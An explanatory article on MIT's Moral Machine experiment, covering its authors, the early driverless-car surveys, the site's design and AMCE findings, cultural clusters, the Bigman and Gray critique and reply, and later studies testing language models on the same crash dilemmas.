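# The researchers behind the Moral Machine experiment and their later work

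## The researchers, their posts and their first surveys on driverless cars

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. Visitors see imagined accidents involving a driverless car and choose whom the car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Millions of people answered, and in 2018 the team published its analysis in the journal *Nature* as "The Moral Machine experiment". The work began in 2015 with a few small online surveys of Americans. Its leaders have since moved on to other questions about people and AI.

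### Who did what

The 2018 paper had eight authors: Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza, Richard Kim, Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan. In 2020 the same eight answered a critique in *Nature*, Bigman and Gray's *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), and their reply included a statement of each person's contribution. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research. Awad and Dsouza helped them design the experiment, and they alone built the platform and collected the data. Kim and Schulz worked on the analysis with Awad, Dsouza and Shariff. All eight shared in interpreting the results and writing, the only work listed for Henrich. The statement covers the reply, not the original paper, but the reply used data from the same site.

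The researchers came from an unusual mix of disciplines. Rahwan is a computer scientist, Shariff a social psychologist and Bonnefon a cognitive psychologist. Dsouza and Kim were at the Media Lab. Schulz worked in the economics department at George Mason University. Henrich, at Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, had long argued that psychologists generalise too readily from Western samples.

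### Where they came from and where they are now

Rahwan received his PhD in information systems from the University of Melbourne in 2005. He then taught at the British University in Dubai and the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi before moving to MIT, where he led Scalable Cooperation, the Media Lab group that developed the Moral Machine. In April 2019 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin announced in *New Director* (2019) that he would head its new Center for Humans and Machines. He kept his MIT professorship until June 2020.

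Rahwan still runs the centre, and the institute's organisation chart of June 2026, in *Spotlight 2026* (2026), lists him as its director. The managing director of the whole institute, as of late 2026, is the psychologist Ulman Lindenberger. The institute's *Contact Persons* list gives him that title, and the *Session Program* for its advisory board meeting in October 2026 schedules him to give the managing director's report. An undated MIT page wrongly gives the title to Rahwan. The job seems to pass between the directors. Lindenberger held it in 2019, and Ralph Hertwig took it over in July 2023, according to the institute's *Institute Structure* page. Rahwan may also have held it at some point, which would explain the MIT page.

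Bonnefon has spent most of his career in Toulouse and is a senior research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. He spent a sabbatical at MIT in 2018 and 2019, around the time the *Nature* paper appeared. In September 2024 he became head of both the Toulouse School of Economics' Social and Behavioral Sciences Department and the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, according to the school's notice *Jean-François Bonnefon* (2024). He lists both posts in his biography, along with a chair in moral artificial intelligence at a Toulouse AI institute. He also chaired a European Commission expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility.

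Shariff studied the psychology of religion before he worked on driverless cars. One of his early papers reports an experiment on whether thoughts of God make people more generous in an anonymous economic game. He received his doctorate from the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2010 and was at the University of Oregon at the time of the first driverless-car surveys. He later moved to the University of California, Irvine, then returned to UBC, whose *Faculty Q&A* introduced him as Canada 150 Research Chair in Moral Psychology. He is now a full professor there, and in 2024 the Royal Society of Canada admitted him to its college for younger scholars.

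Awad led the design and development of the site while he was a student at MIT. He had studied informatics engineering at Tishreen University in Syria and already held a doctorate from Khalifa University in the United Arab Emirates, but he was taking a second master's degree, which he finished in 2017. He stayed at the Media Lab as a postdoctoral researcher until 2019. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics where he is a research associate, describes him as a senior lecturer in economics and in data science and AI at the University of Exeter. He is also affiliated with the Max Planck institute in Berlin, where Rahwan works.

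### From trolleys to cars

The trolley problem is a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named and elaborated. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say turning it is permissible. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say this is wrong, even though the number of deaths is the same. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what besides the number of deaths matters to moral judgement.

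Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, write that driverless cars have made the old trolley cases practically relevant, because somebody has to write the software. They also say past trolley research shows that people try to minimise overall damage, though the footbridge version suggests this is too simple.

A crash dilemma is a version of the trolley problem set on the road, an imagined accident in which a driverless car cannot save everyone and must spare one group or another. Nobody at the scene makes the choice, because engineers make it months or years earlier for every car that runs the same software. Unlike the bystander at the trolley switch, who has no stake in the outcome, a customer may be one of the people at risk and can decide not to buy the car.

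The team collected stated preferences, which are what people say they would want in a hypothetical case, as opposed to what they do when something is at stake. The 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray defends this on the grounds that nobody could yet observe what consumers would choose, so anyone who wanted to settle the ethics before the cars went on sale had only hypothetical answers to go on. That seems right, but it shows only that better data did not exist. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, since they may not capture the real situation. A partial remedy is to have people act in a simulator instead of answering questions, though no one in a simulator gets hurt. Faulhaber and colleagues put participants at the wheel of a virtual car and found that they mostly spared the larger number of avatars, much as survey respondents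 say a driverless car should.

### The six surveys

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) conducted the team's first study of driverless cars, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in June 2016. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in all. They recruited U.S. residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded anyone who failed an easy final question about the scene they had just considered, which was typically a tenth of the sample.

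In the starkest scenario, the car must choose between "killing several pedestrians or killing its own passenger". The first survey asked 182 people about a choice between ten pedestrians and one passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They then rated the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (save the passenger whatever happens) to 100 (minimise deaths and injuries). The median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would really do this, with 67% expecting cars that minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call these cars utilitarian, after the moral doctrine, which in this setting means keeping deaths as low as possible.

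The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Approval of sacrificing the passenger averaged 23% when it would save only one pedestrian, but rose with the number of lives saved and was already strong at five. Most participants sided with the passenger when there was one life on each side, so they did not favor pedestrians as such.

In the third survey (259 people), the researchers asked some participants to picture a family member beside them in the car. Approval of the sacrifice fell but stayed above the middle of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66. Participants also rated how likely they would be to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing ten or twenty pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative.

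The fourth survey (267 people) measured the same gap in a different way. Participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and then by how likely they were to buy one. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a purchase. The drop was smaller than in the third survey, where a family member was in the car, but it came from people who had just considered the moral and personal questions side by side.

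The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people judged a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or a computer made it, with a median of 70. They were more willing to see the law require it of computers than of humans, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. In the most favourable version, where the computer saved ten lives, the confidence interval ran from 33 to 46. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

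The median of 21 is a point on a likelihood scale, not the percentage of people who would buy the car. Participants answered moments after imagining their own death or their child's, which real buyers would not be asked to do. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and the younger men among them were keener on driverless cars than the rest. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, since every choice led to a known number of deaths. Differences between answers within a survey are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the answers being compared came from the same kind of sample and the same artificial setting. Bonnefon and colleagues describe the gap in the sixth survey as public sentiment "at the very beginning of a new public issue", which might not last.

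### Why the result is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if all act that way. Someone who sometimes rides in a car and sometimes crosses the street is safer on foot if other people's cars minimise casualties, but safer as a passenger in a car that puts its passengers first, whatever cars other people buy. If all buyers choose protective cars for this reason, more people die than need to. The participants' answers fit this pattern, since they wanted casualty-minimising cars on the road but a protective one for themselves.

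The fit is looser than it looks, though, because casualty-minimising cars benefit everyone only if people spend time both as passengers and as pedestrians. Somebody who rides everywhere and hardly ever walks might be worse off with such cars, and that person's preference for a protective car reflects an ordinary conflict of interest with pedestrians.

Governments usually deal with such problems by compulsion. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the case to rules requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school, but they worry that compulsion could backfire here. They cite an estimate that driverless cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. Most of that gain would come from preventing ordinary crashes, and very little from how the software resolves the rare crash dilemma. If the casualty-minimising rule added a hypothetical 1% to the lives that driverless cars would save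 each year anyway, a law that put buyers off and delayed the cars by one year would cancel a hundred years of the rule's benefits.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a delay that nobody has measured. The people surveyed expressed reluctance just after a researcher had made them think about dying in their own car. Buyers might not give much thought to an event this rare. Bonnefon and colleagues expect that they would, because such crashes are emotionally vivid and would be widely publicized. If they are wrong, a law could do a modest amount of good with little harm.

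### Why a few thousand answers were not enough

The six surveys mainly varied the number of people at risk, who was in the car and whether a law applied. The paper in *Science* ended with the harder questions of whether the software should take the ages of passengers and pedestrians into account, and whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider. Bonnefon and colleagues also expected attitudes to such trade-offs to differ between cultures, which they could not test because all their participants were American.

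Each added feature multiplies the number of possible scenarios. The Moral Machine would eventually vary nine features. Even if each had only two settings, that would make 2⁹, or 512, combinations, and the 1,928 participants of the first surveys would have supplied fewer than four people for each. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the team said this was why ordinary surveys can handle only a few features at a time and why theirs needed an unusual scale. That slightly overstates the problem, because a researcher who wants only the average effect of each feature can manage with far fewer answers by pooling them across all the combinations. But pooling does not help much with measuring how one feature changes the weight of another, or with repeating the whole analysis for each of a hundred countries.

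Paying that many people, even at 25 cents each, would have been expensive, and Mechanical Turk could not have supplied them from all over the world. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon had the idea for a public website before their *Science* paper was in print. They had called in that paper for a collective discussion of what driverless cars should do, and the site also served that purpose by letting visitors compare their answers with other people's. The team could reach many more people this way but had no control over who took part.

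## How the Moral Machine worked and what it found

The site opened in June 2016 in English, and the team added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017. By December 2017, the cut-off for the published analysis, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used these decisions to estimate how much each of nine features of a crash dilemma affects people's choices, and how much those effects depend on who is choosing and where they live.

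### One session

A session consisted of 13 crash dilemmas. In each one, the brakes of a driverless car had suddenly failed, and two pictures showed what would happen if it stayed on course or swerved. Either way, one group would die and the other would live. The visitor read the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one of the pictures, with no option to treat the groups equally. A button brought up a written description, which helped because a small icon of a female doctor is easy to misread.

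Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters. Besides ordinary men and women, the characters included children, a baby in a stroller, elderly people, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Twelve of the dilemmas tested six features of the groups: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. Each feature had two dilemmas. The software built most of these dilemmas by pairing characters. In a gender dilemma, every female character on one side had a male counterpart on the other, so a girl and a female athlete might face a boy and a male athlete. Age dilemmas set children against adults, adults against elderly people, or children against elderly people. In a number dilemma, one side had the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. The remaining dilemma was fully random, so any characters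 could appear on either side.

Three more features varied throughout the session. The software chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing. It also chose whether the dilemma was between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or where there was no signal. No dilemma was between two groups of passengers, because that would have required a second car.

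In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 ways to make up the groups in the six kinds of dilemma. The three other features multiply this by 18 (2 × 3 × 3), giving 25,594,686 possible dilemmas, usually rounded to 26 million. About 21 million of these are number dilemmas, where the extra characters can be anyone, and only 8,298 are age dilemmas. Participants made roughly 6 million decisions on each of the six kinds, so they judged a typical age dilemma hundreds of times but never saw most of the number dilemmas.

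After the 13th dilemma, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most often, which they had sacrificed most often, and how their priorities compared with other people's. They could share this summary on social media. From October 2016 they could also fill in a survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and the paper's analysis of individual differences uses data from the 492,921 people who did. Many people played more than once, and seeing the summary might have changed how they answered the next time. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only each person's first complete session, and the results hardly changed.

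### From choices to the AMCE

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that varies many features of two options at once and infers from people's choices how much each feature matters. Political scientists use it to study elections, for example by asking people to choose between fictional candidates who differ in age, education and income. Participants don't have to say how important age is. If the researcher assigns the features at random, the other differences between older and younger candidates cancel out over many choices, leaving the effect of age.

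The measure of that effect is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one feature changes the chance of being spared, averaged over all the other features. To calculate it, Awad and colleagues split each dilemma into two records, one for each group, and gave a group 1 if the participant spared it and 0 if not. The AMCE for age is the average for the younger groups minus the average for the older groups:

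AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old) = 0.49

The difference of 0.49 means that participants spared the young group in about 74.5% of cases and the old group in 25.5%. According to the supplement, participants had to spare exactly one group, and the main analysis always set a young group against an old one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. "Young" here means the younger of the two groups, which could consist of adults if the others were elderly.

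The size of the effect depends on this design. The team later added a small number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young people against young people, but left them out of the main results. When both groups are young, age cannot affect which one survives. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. The AMCE for age would then fall to about 0.25 without any change in people's opinions.

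The AMCE combines how many people care about a feature with how much they care, so the 74.5% figure does not show that 74.5% of people want cars to spare the young. That could be true, if they always chose the young group and everyone else always chose the old one. But the same figure would result if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, since those who ignored it would still spare the young group half the time. It would also result if everybody had a mild preference for the young that other features, such as a red light, could outweigh.

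### What participants preferred

All nine features made a difference on average. From the strongest effect to the weakest, they were:

| Feature | Participants favoured | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets |
| Number | More characters | Fewer characters |
| Age | The young | The elderly |
| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally |
| Social status | Executives | Homeless people |
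| Fitness | Athletic characters | Large characters |
| Gender | Female characters | Male characters |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians | Passengers |
| Intervention | Staying on course | Swerving |

Awad and colleagues single out the preferences for sparing humans, saving more lives and sparing the young as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least as matters policymakers should consider. Germany's ethics rules for driverless cars forbid using age as a criterion, and the researchers do not think governments must follow public opinion on age. But they predict a strong backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices children in a real dilemma.

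The effects at the bottom of the table are small. The AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, which by the same arithmetic means that participants let the car carry on in 53% of cases and made it swerve in 47%. The preference is real, because with tens of millions of decisions the margin of error is tiny. An accepted manuscript of the paper describes this preference and the one for pedestrians as apparently too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates, but the published version omits this remark.

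The fully random dilemmas allowed the team to compare individual characters. A lone girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than a lone ordinary adult, and a lone cat was 16 points less likely. Participants spared the baby in the stroller most often, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat. These figures are not comparable with the AMCE for age, because the other group could contain any characters.

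Respondents' personal characteristics had little effect on their preferences. When Awad and colleagues included all six survey characteristics in one statistical model, none had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference. Men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, and religious participants were slightly more inclined to spare humans over pets. No preference reversed direction between men and women, rich and poor, or conservatives and progressives. An effect just under 0.1 would be small compared with the strong preferences, but not compared with weak ones such as the preference for staying on course, which is only 0.06.

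### Three clusters of countries

The site inferred each visitor's country from their internet address. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs and converted them into standard scores, which show how far a country lies above or below the average country on each feature. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the countries and groups with the most similar scores until all of them were in a single tree. The tree has three main branches, which the team labelled Western, Eastern and Southern.

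The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French connections.

The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing high-status characters were strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. Southern participants also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit characters, and a weaker preference than the others for humans over pets. The preference for staying on course was strongest in the Western cluster. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who cross legally were similar in all three clusters.

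These are mostly differences of degree. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, show this with scores from the Moral Machine website, which rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1. The United States scores 0.68 on sparing more lives, and Japan scores 0. Japanese participants still preferred to save the larger group, but less strongly than participants in any of the other 116 countries on the scale.

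The clusters loosely match familiar cultural regions. Awad and colleagues compared a finer division into nine clusters with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists base on surveys of values. About 59% of countries belonged to the main cultural group in their cluster, far more than random sorting produced. There are still many exceptions. Brazil is in a cluster with Russia, Poland and Kazakhstan, and Vietnam is in one with Britain and the United States. Some of the odd placements may be noise, because the method gives a country with 101 participants the same weight as one with 448,125.

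Language does not seem to explain the pattern. When the team used only the decisions of people who had not opened the written description, nearly the same clusters appeared, with a few changes among the countries linked to France.

### Law and inequality

Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences with national statistics, including the World Bank's rule-of-law index, which measures confidence in a country's laws, courts and police. Across 122 countries, the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally was stronger where the rule of law was stronger. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 means that two lists put countries in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in that preference. The team suggests that people who grow up with weak institutions see more rule-breaking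 and less punishment for it, and so become more tolerant of jaywalkers.

The correlation between income inequality and sparing high-status characters was stronger, at 0.41 across 98 countries. Participants in more unequal countries were more likely to save the executive and sacrifice the homeless person. The paper offers two explanations. People may get used to inequality and absorb it into their moral views, or egalitarian norms may limit both a country's inequality and the bias in its citizens' answers.

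The supplement contains a third explanation. Well-off people were over-represented in the self-selected sample, and probably more so in unequal countries, so the answers may partly reflect the views of the rich about people like themselves. A correlation across countries cannot show which explanation is right. Awad and colleagues treat the fit with national statistics as a sign that the data are reliable, but if the third explanation is right, this correlation results partly from who took part.

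### Classic trolley cases in 42 countries

In June 2017 the team added a "Classic" mode with three traditional trolley cases and no cars. Two were the familiar cases of switching the trolley to a side track and pushing a large man off a footbridge. In the third, called Loop, the side track curves back towards the five people, who survive only because the trolley hits the person on it and stops. One person's body saves the five, as in the footbridge case, but nobody has to push anyone. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had completed all three cases, using only countries with at least 200 such participants.

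Averaged over countries, 81% of participants would flip the switch, 72% would divert the trolley in Loop and 51% would push the man. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Earlier studies had found the same order in many places, but often with too few people to confirm the small gap between Switch and Loop. Awad and colleagues take the result as evidence that the order comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

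The 51% figure for the footbridge is surprisingly high, since philosophers usually cite it as a case where most people refuse. Awad and colleagues point to research showing that younger generations accept such sacrifices more readily, but acknowledge that the make-up of their sample could be responsible. Three-quarters of respondents were men, and three-quarters were under 32. The sample's make-up matters less for the order of the cases, since each person judged all three.

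The willingness to sacrifice one person varied a good deal between countries, and was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan. It was also higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations ranging from 0.56 in Loop to 0.67 in Switch. The proposed explanation is that people tend to distrust anyone who endorses such a sacrifice, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. But the team had mobility scores for only some of the countries, and a handful of Asian ones accounted for most of the pattern. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

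### Testing language models on the same dilemmas

Several studies since 2025 have used the Moral Machine to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines how a model's choices depend on the kind of person it is told to be. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) makes the widest comparison of models. It tests 75 versions with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

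Takemoto generated 10,000 crash dilemmas that varied the same nine features and asked each model to choose. Models that reason at length before answering got only the first 5,000, because they take longer. From each model's choices Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs, then measured how far they were from the human ones. If m₁ to m₉ are the model's values and h₁ to h₉ the human values, the distance is

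D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models were closer to the human averages. The distance fell roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, which left little time for a trend to show.

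A short distance from the human results is not obviously desirable. The human AMCE for age is 0.49, so a model that always spared the young, with an AMCE of 1, would be about as far from it as a model that ignored age. The human figure is moderate partly because people disagree, and a single model can match it only by sparing the young in some dilemmas and the old in others. A perfect match would also require favouring executives over homeless people. Takemoto acknowledges that the measure compares models with the average of a mostly Western group of participants, not with a universal moral standard.

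*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by asking models to predict what percentage of people gave each answer. It combines the Moral Machine data with 19 other datasets on human choices and opinions. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across all 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming an even split and 100 is a perfect prediction.

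Ng and Kasneci tested whether models reflect the differences between countries. They asked whom a robot should help first, rather than whom a car should spare. In one example, a child and a grandparent both need comforting. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 57,600 such choices in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The models mostly failed to reproduce the differences between the four countries, and they did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in English and Spanish. In many cases they favoured the larger group almost every time, whatever the country, so their choices could not show the gap between American and Japanese participants.

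## Objections to the experiment and the team's replies

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a driverless car should treat two groups equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, suspected that this explained much of why visitors apparently wanted to favour women, the young and the rich. In April 2019 they ran a simplified version of the experiment and let some participants choose equal treatment.

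### The missing option

For their main study, Bigman and Gray surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to resemble the two populations in age, gender and ethnicity. They left out the choice between humans and pets and asked about the other eight features one at a time, as questions of general policy. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

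Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those given equal treatment as a third option chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, and equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

Bigman and Gray say their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. The preferences are in the same direction, but gender was one of the weakest on the Moral Machine site, whereas nearly nine in ten people in the two-option study chose to spare women because they had no other information. A large majority can evidently come from a preference that hardly anyone would want a car to act on.

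The third option might have been popular only because it didn't mention killing. To check, Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans the same questions but reworded that option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was the question about the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

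In a third study, 993 Americans decided which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the structure of the crash, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

Bigman and Gray also argue that if the site had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but would not have shown that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. They think the same is true of sex, age and class.

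### The team's reply

*Nature* published the team's reply alongside the critique. The team accepts that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but argues that their choices could still reflect one. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so people who thought cars should ignore age could decide by another feature, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the team argues, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

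That claim is too strong. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which could result even if more than a million of the site's 2.3 million visitors ignored age, as long as the others always spared the young.

The team's point about wording is better, although wording affected the size of the majorities for equality and does not explain why they exist. In the main study, the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. The team suggests an equally accurate version of the third, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, which used the less flattering wording, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the participants, who included no British people and were not a representative sample. On gender, the drop was only about five points.

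The team also had unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team answers from 585,531 users.

For species, number, age and law, the answers leaned clearly to one side, and the midpoint was not the most common choice. Most often, visitors chose the midpoint for fitness, gender, swerving and passengers versus pedestrians, which fits the weak preferences on those four in the original results. The slider and dilemma answers clearly differed only on social status. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but mostly chose equality on the slider. The team concedes that visitors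 would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in the dilemma answers.

Each slider, however, started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had spared several children would find the age slider already set towards the baby and would have to drag it back to the middle to show that they valued both equally. The team repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, between 190,862 and 581,496 per slider. This excludes people who left a slider alone, but not those who stopped short because of where it started. Starting the sliders at random positions would have dealt with the problem.

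The starting position can't be the whole explanation, because visitors still set the status slider to equality. The preference for the young therefore looks more considered than the preference for executives. It is unclear how many people prefer the young, because the reply gives no percentage to compare with Bigman and Gray's 80%.

The two findings are compatible. Many people may think that a car forced to choose between a child and an old man should save the child, and still prefer a car that doesn't take age into account. The team suggests something similar, that the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences".

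### Who took part

Bigman and Gray's main study also provides some support for the Moral Machine. Its participants were much more representative of the public than the site's visitors, yet those given only two options favored the same choices as the visitors. At least in the United States and Britain, the direction of the preferences does not seem to be due to who visited the site.

Awad and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that their sample was self-selected, so the people who took part may differ from the population they come from. The sample's size does not fix this, because more answers reduce random error but not bias. The team argued that their visitors probably resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would be the first to use driverless cars. That would make the sample reasonable for predicting early sales, but less suitable for setting policy, which also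 affects pedestrians who will never buy such a car.

The researchers offered several checks. They reweighted the answers so that under-represented groups counted for more, which can correct for characteristics they measured but not for an interest in websites about driverless cars. They also checked whether the results fitted what social scientists already knew about the countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its answers differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This is better evidence for the differences between countries than for the worldwide averages, because if young men were over-represented everywhere, the averages could be wrong while the differences stayed much the same.

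In a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected to any policy built on the results. The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, because Awad and colleagues had written that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", and they hoped governments would hold inclusive consultations of their own. But they wanted policymakers to take the results into account in the meantime.

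### Rare crashes and everyday risks

Participants in the Moral Machine knew who would die in each case, and the imaginary car recognised everyone perfectly. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. A real car would have to act on probabilities. If swerving has a 60% chance of killing one child and staying on course has a 30% chance of killing two elderly people, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 either way. Most participants would spare a child over an elderly person when the outcomes are certain, but their answers do not show how much extra risk to other people they would accept to protect a child.

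Some engineers doubted that the choice would ever come up. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes an engineer on Google's driverless-car project, who said that its cars had never had to pick between a stroller and a grandmother. The engineer added that a car in that position would probably have made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and that the answer would almost always be to brake hard. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) also favours braking. It concludes from the physics of braking and tyre grip that, given how little the car would know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

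In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) also find such dilemmas of limited use to engineers and lawyers. We presume that people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to cope with new situations, but we can't yet presume the same of driverless cars. De Freitas and colleagues therefore propose making common sense part of the test that these cars have to pass.

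Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on a rule however rare the dilemmas are. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, add that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no way to choose when every path is likely to end in casualties. Neither argument is a strong reply to the engineers, who already treat braking in a straight line as a rule. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, notes that some people look for the moral dilemmas in normal driving instead, such as how heavily a car should brake.

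The team's most persuasive answer, the statistical trolley problem, also starts from normal driving. The argument is that small design choices, repeated over millions of journeys, shift deaths from one kind of road user to another, even if no single crash poses a dilemma. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Shariff gave the example of a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If the car always keeps a little closer to the bicycle lane, it is slightly less likely to hit other vehicles and slightly more likely to hit cyclists.

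As an invented example, suppose driverless cars pass between a truck and a cyclist a billion times a year. If the car stays in the centre of the lane, each pass has a 2 in 100 million chance of killing someone in the car and the same chance of killing the cyclist. If it moves towards the cyclist, the chance of killing someone in the car falls to 1.2 in 100 million and the chance of killing the cyclist rises to 2.6 in 100 million.

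| Position in the lane | Deaths in cars | Deaths of cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Closer to the bicycle lane | 12 | 26 | 38 |

The second position saves two lives a year overall, because eight fewer people in cars die but six more cyclists do. In any one pass the cyclist's risk rises by only six in a billion, too little for anyone on the street to notice. Engineers can't avoid the choice by programming the car to brake, because it has to drive somewhere in the lane.

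The statistical trolley problem answers the complaint that the dilemmas are rare, and it doesn't require the car to know who is a doctor. But it also makes most of the Moral Machine's data irrelevant, because a car's position in its lane does not depend on whether the cyclist is fit, female or an executive. The features that carry over most directly are the number of deaths and the choice between people inside and outside the car, and participants had only a weak preference on the second. They were also judging certain deaths, not tiny changes in risk. The statistical trolley problem is also compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' proposal, since a driving test could measure how much room a car leaves for cyclists.

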